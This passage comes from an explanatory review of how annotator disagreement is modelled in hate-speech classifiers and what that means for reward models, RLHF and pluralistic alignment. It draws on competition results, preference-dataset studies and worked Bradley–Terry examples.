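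The F1 of 51.3 and the spread of 9.3 both depend on a sampling rule that nobody could use in practice. The rule picks equal numbers of posts that the new annotator will label hateful and not hateful, so it requires those labels in advance. At a rate of 13% hateful, a person would have to read about 500 tweets to supply 64 hateful ones. A usable rule, which picks the posts the first annotators disagreed on most, did nearly as well, with an F1 of 50.6 and a spread of 11.1.

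The paper also reverses one of the 2022 results. On both datasets, training a separate model for each annotator beat the shared encoder with heads, probably because every annotator had labelled every post, so each model had enough data. Sharing an encoder seems to help mainly when labels are sparse, as they were on Gab. Adaptation with a quarter of the Gab labels scored 46.7, against 45.1 for heads trained on all of them.

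### From heads to examples in a prompt

By 2025, researchers had another way to model a person: show a language model some of that person's past labels and ask it to predict the next one. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report a competition that tested such systems alongside ones closer to the 2022 design. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and most of them tried to predict individual annotators' labels. The figures below give the average error of the best system on each dataset and of a baseline that always gives the most frequent label:

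| Task | Annotators | Training labels per annotator | Best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 120 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 29 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 400 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 361 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On the irony data, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that this was because of the large number of annotators. That can't fully explain it, since the sarcasm data had more annotators with fewer labels each, and several teams still clearly beat the baseline. People rated sarcasm from 1 to 6, which may show a person's habits more clearly than a yes or no. The two tasks with four annotators also came with written explanations of the labels, which the best systems used.

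The overall winner, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained it on more than 40 datasets in which people's answers vary or are uncertain, then on the competition's own data. For each prediction, the prompt contained as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit, an average of 16 to 35 depending on the dataset.

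Those examples improved the model's predictions much more than demographic details did. With only one example in the prompt, the error rose from 0.289 to 0.305 on irony and from 0.119 to 0.216 on paraphrase. The paraphrase prompts also included the annotator's ID, and the model had already trained on that person's labels, so it evidently made better use of examples in the prompt than of what it had learned in training. Removing age, gender and other demographic details made a slight difference on irony and no significant difference on the other three datasets.

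Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) came second overall with a similar approach, using ten examples per annotator. But their error of 0.300 on irony was not significantly better than the baseline's.

The competition also asked teams to predict the split of labels on each example. The three best teams overall did this by predicting individual annotators' labels and adding them up, much as the 2022 paper had proposed. But on irony, a system with no information about annotators tied for first place, another sign that predicting how much people will disagree doesn't always require knowing who they are. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition didn't show how well these systems would work for a new annotator.

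### Clustering annotators

For datasets with thousands of annotators, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran suggested giving each cluster of like-minded annotators its own head. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea on a large scale in *Beyond Majority Voting* (May 2026). They measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on the examples both had labelled, correcting for chance in most tasks, and used these scores to sort annotators into three groups, or five in one dataset. They then trained one head on each group's majority labels. The method needs only anonymous annotator IDs, not demographic details.

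The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Clustering applied to only 15 of these, because in the others each annotator already counted as a cluster. On those 15, heads for clusters beat heads for individuals 11 times, with a median gain of 2 points of macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. On Gab the score rose from 71.9 to 73.6, within the variation between runs. Some gains were much larger. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, where one of eleven annotators had supplied 46% of the labels and another 4%, the score rose from 25.1 to 62.5.

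The paper's comparisons with majority voting are less reliable. Its majority-trained model scored 47.4 on Gab, about what a program that always answered "not hate" would get. On isiZulu hate speech, the majority-trained model scored 21.0 and the heads 89.7, a gap so large that the majority-trained model probably failed to train properly. For English emotions, the majority figure of 46.0 matches the average from the 2022 paper, which used a different language model, so the difference between the majority and clustered results may reflect the newer language model as much as the clustering.

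Clustering also leaves a smaller version of the problem it is meant to solve, because an annotator who agrees with nobody still has to join a cluster, where the others can outvote them. Belay and colleagues score the final predictions against the majority label, so their results can't show whether the method preserves such an annotator's view.

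## What follows for learning human values from feedback?

The 2022 paper and the 2023 stereotype study both concern classifiers for short social media posts, not chatbots trained on human preferences, so any lesson for teaching AI systems human values is an inference. That inference is worth exploring because chatbot developers also collect judgments that people disagree about, and usually turn them into a single score.

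### From votes to rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes it, annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This assumes that people have a preference, that the comparison captures it, and that combining the votes recovers the true signal when people disagree. The last assumption is much the same as the one behind Dawid and Skene's method for labels.

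Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the same curve as in the Rasch model, with the scores of two answers in place of a person's tendency and a post's difficulty.

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. If the reward model trains on every vote, the best fit is a 60% chance of preferring A, which requires a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 between the scores of A and B. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the model trains only on the fact that A won. A gap of 2 then predicts that result with 88% confidence, and a gap of 5 with 99%. Because a larger gap always fits better, the gap grows without limit unless training stops or the developer penalises extreme scores.

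A chatbot that only maximises reward picks A in both cases. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so the size of the reward gap can matter. With the standard penalty, if the two answers were equally likely before training, the trained chatbot gives A over B at odds of e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A gap of 0.41 leads the chatbot to give A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Training on every vote therefore doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will still give the minority's answer.

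The gap also doesn't show why the choices are split. Sixty people might firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 might be nearly indifferent and each choose A six times in ten. The totals are the same, and only repeated choices by the same people could distinguish the two cases. *MiCRo* (2025) tries to separate groups with different preferences by fitting several Bradley–Terry models at once, with weights that depend on the prompt.

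A multi-annotator reward model, with a separate prediction for each person, would preserve the 60–40 split, but it would not determine how to combine the predictions. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran leave that choice to whoever uses the model, and it can change the result. Suppose the 60 people rate A at 6 out of 10 and B at 5, while the other 40 rate A at 1 and B at 4. Majority vote picks A, but B has the higher average (4.6 against 4.0) and is better for the less satisfied group.

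### What do people disagree about?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagreed in two preference datasets. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers in MultiPref, and three to five judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Leaving out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

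Much of this disagreement had little to do with values. In the samples the researchers examined, the most common cause was how long or detailed an answer should be, a factor in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear requests contributed to about a fifth. Disagreements about safety refusals made up 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. The 39% and 24% are therefore poor estimates of how often people hold conflicting values.

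Ordinary reward models did not detect when annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained several on these datasets and checked whether a small gap between two scores indicated disagreement. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Bradley–Terry models achieved between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every vote instead of the majority made almost no difference, so real training can fall far short of the 60–40 example.

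A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score did somewhat better at detecting disagreement. The variance lets it distinguish answers that most annotators consider tied from answers that divide them. Suppose the average gap between two answers is zero, and annotators call any gap smaller than 0.5 a tie and any gap above 1.5 a strong preference. If the gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 95% of them will call it a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13% will, while 31% will strongly prefer one answer and 31% the other. This model scored 0.62 at detecting disagreement on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so it would still miss many disagreements. It was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models at predicting which answer people preferred.

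People can accept several answers to a prompt without disagreeing with each other. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking only one would discard an answer that most of the people judging it accepted. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, for the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

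The 79% figure mainly reflects how often participants accepted answers. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. The participants' written reasons, some of which drew on local or cultural knowledge, are stronger evidence of real differences in outlook.

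### Does keeping the disagreement change the chatbot?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested this by training language models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. They then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model, and varied how they handled disagreement:

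| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First annotator's rating only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

The paper emphasises that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority vote. But using the average rating, which also discards the disagreement, did nearly as well. The advantage may therefore come mostly from preserving how strongly people felt, which a majority vote does not. The poor result for unanimous ratings is probably due to a lack of data, since annotators agreed on only about 15% of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs.

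The models also behaved differently depending on whose ratings they learned from. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned these scores, so they show that a group's feedback changes a model's behaviour, but not that the group would be happier with the result. Agreement within each group was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model meant to represent women or conservatives still overrides the judgments of many of them.

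Separate reward models for each group may serve minorities better than a pooled one. *PAFO* (2026) observes that a model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority group's preferences, so it continues training copies of that model on each minority group's data. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that group-specific models predicted each group's choices better. It calls its work preliminary, and it did not test the answers a chatbot would give after such training or weigh the gain against the extra computation.

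### Dehghani on narrowing and pluralism

Dehghani's concern is broader than reward models. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that large language models threaten the variety of human language, perspective and reasoning. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the article as an opinion piece, although the 2025 preprint was presented as a review. The article combines review and opinion, which deserve different amounts of trust.

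The preprint cites experiments as evidence for several effects. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF makes a model's writing less varied. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when Indian participants used a language model to write about topics such as food, their essays became more like those of Americans. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that when people wrote with a model that favoured one side of an issue, their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

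The larger claim, that widespread use of language models will make whole societies think more alike, is a forecast, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack long-term studies of it. They also trace much of the narrowing to an earlier stage of training, when models learn to predict likely words from text that overrepresents dominant cultures. If they are right, better feedback can fix only part of the problem. They list as an open question whether feedback training could ever be enough.

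Independent work supports the narrower claim about feedback. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested ten open models on which colours they associate with words and which concepts they judge similar. Models trained on human or AI preferences generally showed less variety than versions without that training, and no model matched the variety among people. But colour associations are very different from moral or political values.

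Sourati and colleagues want "pluralistic alignment", a term from Sorensen and colleagues (2024), to guide development. The term covers several aims, which lead to different ways of handling the 60–40 split. A chatbot could present both answers, adapt to the user's stated perspective, or give A 60% of the time and B 40%. The last option would match the population but leave each user's answer to chance.

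Training a model to match the spread of opinion is also hard. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that a common training method, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt, pushes such a model towards the majority answer. The paper offers a correction, but warns that a model trained on a population's opinions will reproduce its disagreements too, so developers need to choose the population carefully.

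Dehghani and his colleagues want the added diversity to come from real human differences instead of random variation, according to Grimmett in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* reports on a second opinion piece from the group, led by Yalda Daryani. In it, they argue that companies hire annotators from many countries but train them to judge answers by standardised Western criteria, and they recommend using several standards instead.

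### Perspective or prejudice?

The 2022 paper treats annotator disagreement as perspective worth keeping, but the 2023 study found that some of it is associated with stereotypes about the group a post mentions. A system that preserves every view will preserve the prejudiced ones, though majority vote also keeps any prejudice that most annotators share.

Labels alone cannot show whether an annotator disagrees with the majority out of insight or prejudice. One annotator may notice coded attacks on Muslims that others miss, while another may dismiss obvious attacks because they dislike Muslims. Both depart from the majority, and both may do so consistently. Men in Ali and colleagues' study rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but that figure doesn't show whether men were overlooking harm, women were overestimating it, or they had different and equally reasonable standards.

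One response is to recruit a wider range of annotators, but this is expensive and does little about prejudices that most of society shares. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that representing a population's views on each example takes dozens or even hundreds of people. At 100 labels per post, the Gab Hate Corpus would have needed about 2.8 million labels, roughly thirty times as many as it has. Outsiders often cannot check how varied a commercial chatbot's annotators were. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

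Another option is to model the bias, as the 2023 study suggests. A developer could ask annotators how competent they think each group is, estimate how those ratings affect their labels, and predict the labels they would have given if they had rated every group equally. At the 2023 survey's rate of 0.07 in log-odds per point of perceived competence, the correction for someone who rates two groups four points apart would be 0.28, enough to move a 50% chance of a hate label to 57%.

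This correction requires annotators to reveal their prejudices honestly, the developer to store them, and someone to decide which attitudes count as bias. It also assumes that the stereotype caused the difference in labels, which the survey could not establish. If personal experience of a group shaped both the rating and the label, the correction would remove knowledge along with bias.

### Writing a rule instead

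The third option is to stop asking annotators for their own views. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which records what annotators believe, from prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply a written rule. They recommend choosing one deliberately, because a dataset that follows neither approach properly reflects neither a clear set of beliefs nor a consistent standard.

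They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 tweets:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition made no difference by this measure, so the detail in the guidelines seems to be what helped. Annotators can still disagree when they have a manual, as they did for the Gab Hate Corpus, which had a low kappa.

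Clear rules may help reward models too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that training on pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format, while clear annotation protocols improved their scores on every benchmark tested. This is a serious argument against simply pooling everyone's votes. But a benchmark that counts one answer as correct will favour a model trained on one consistent standard, and its scores are weak evidence of how well the model represents people who reject that standard.

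A rule also moves the choice of values from the annotators to the people who write it. If the writers overlook attacks on a group, annotators who follow the rule carefully will consistently overlook them too, and their high agreement will make the labels look reliable. But outsiders can read the rule and object to it, which they can't do with thousands of private judgments. Rules also have gaps, which annotators fill with their own views. Röttger and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it.

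The best choice probably depends on the question. On length and format, a developer can follow each user's preference with little risk of preserving a prejudice. A ban on answers that degrade a group has to apply to all users, even if some annotators disagree. Contested political questions are harder. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Favoring either position would mean rejecting the view of about half the respondents, and some people on each side would call the other's view unjust. A chatbot could describe both positions, but its developer would still have to decide which other views deserve the same treatment.
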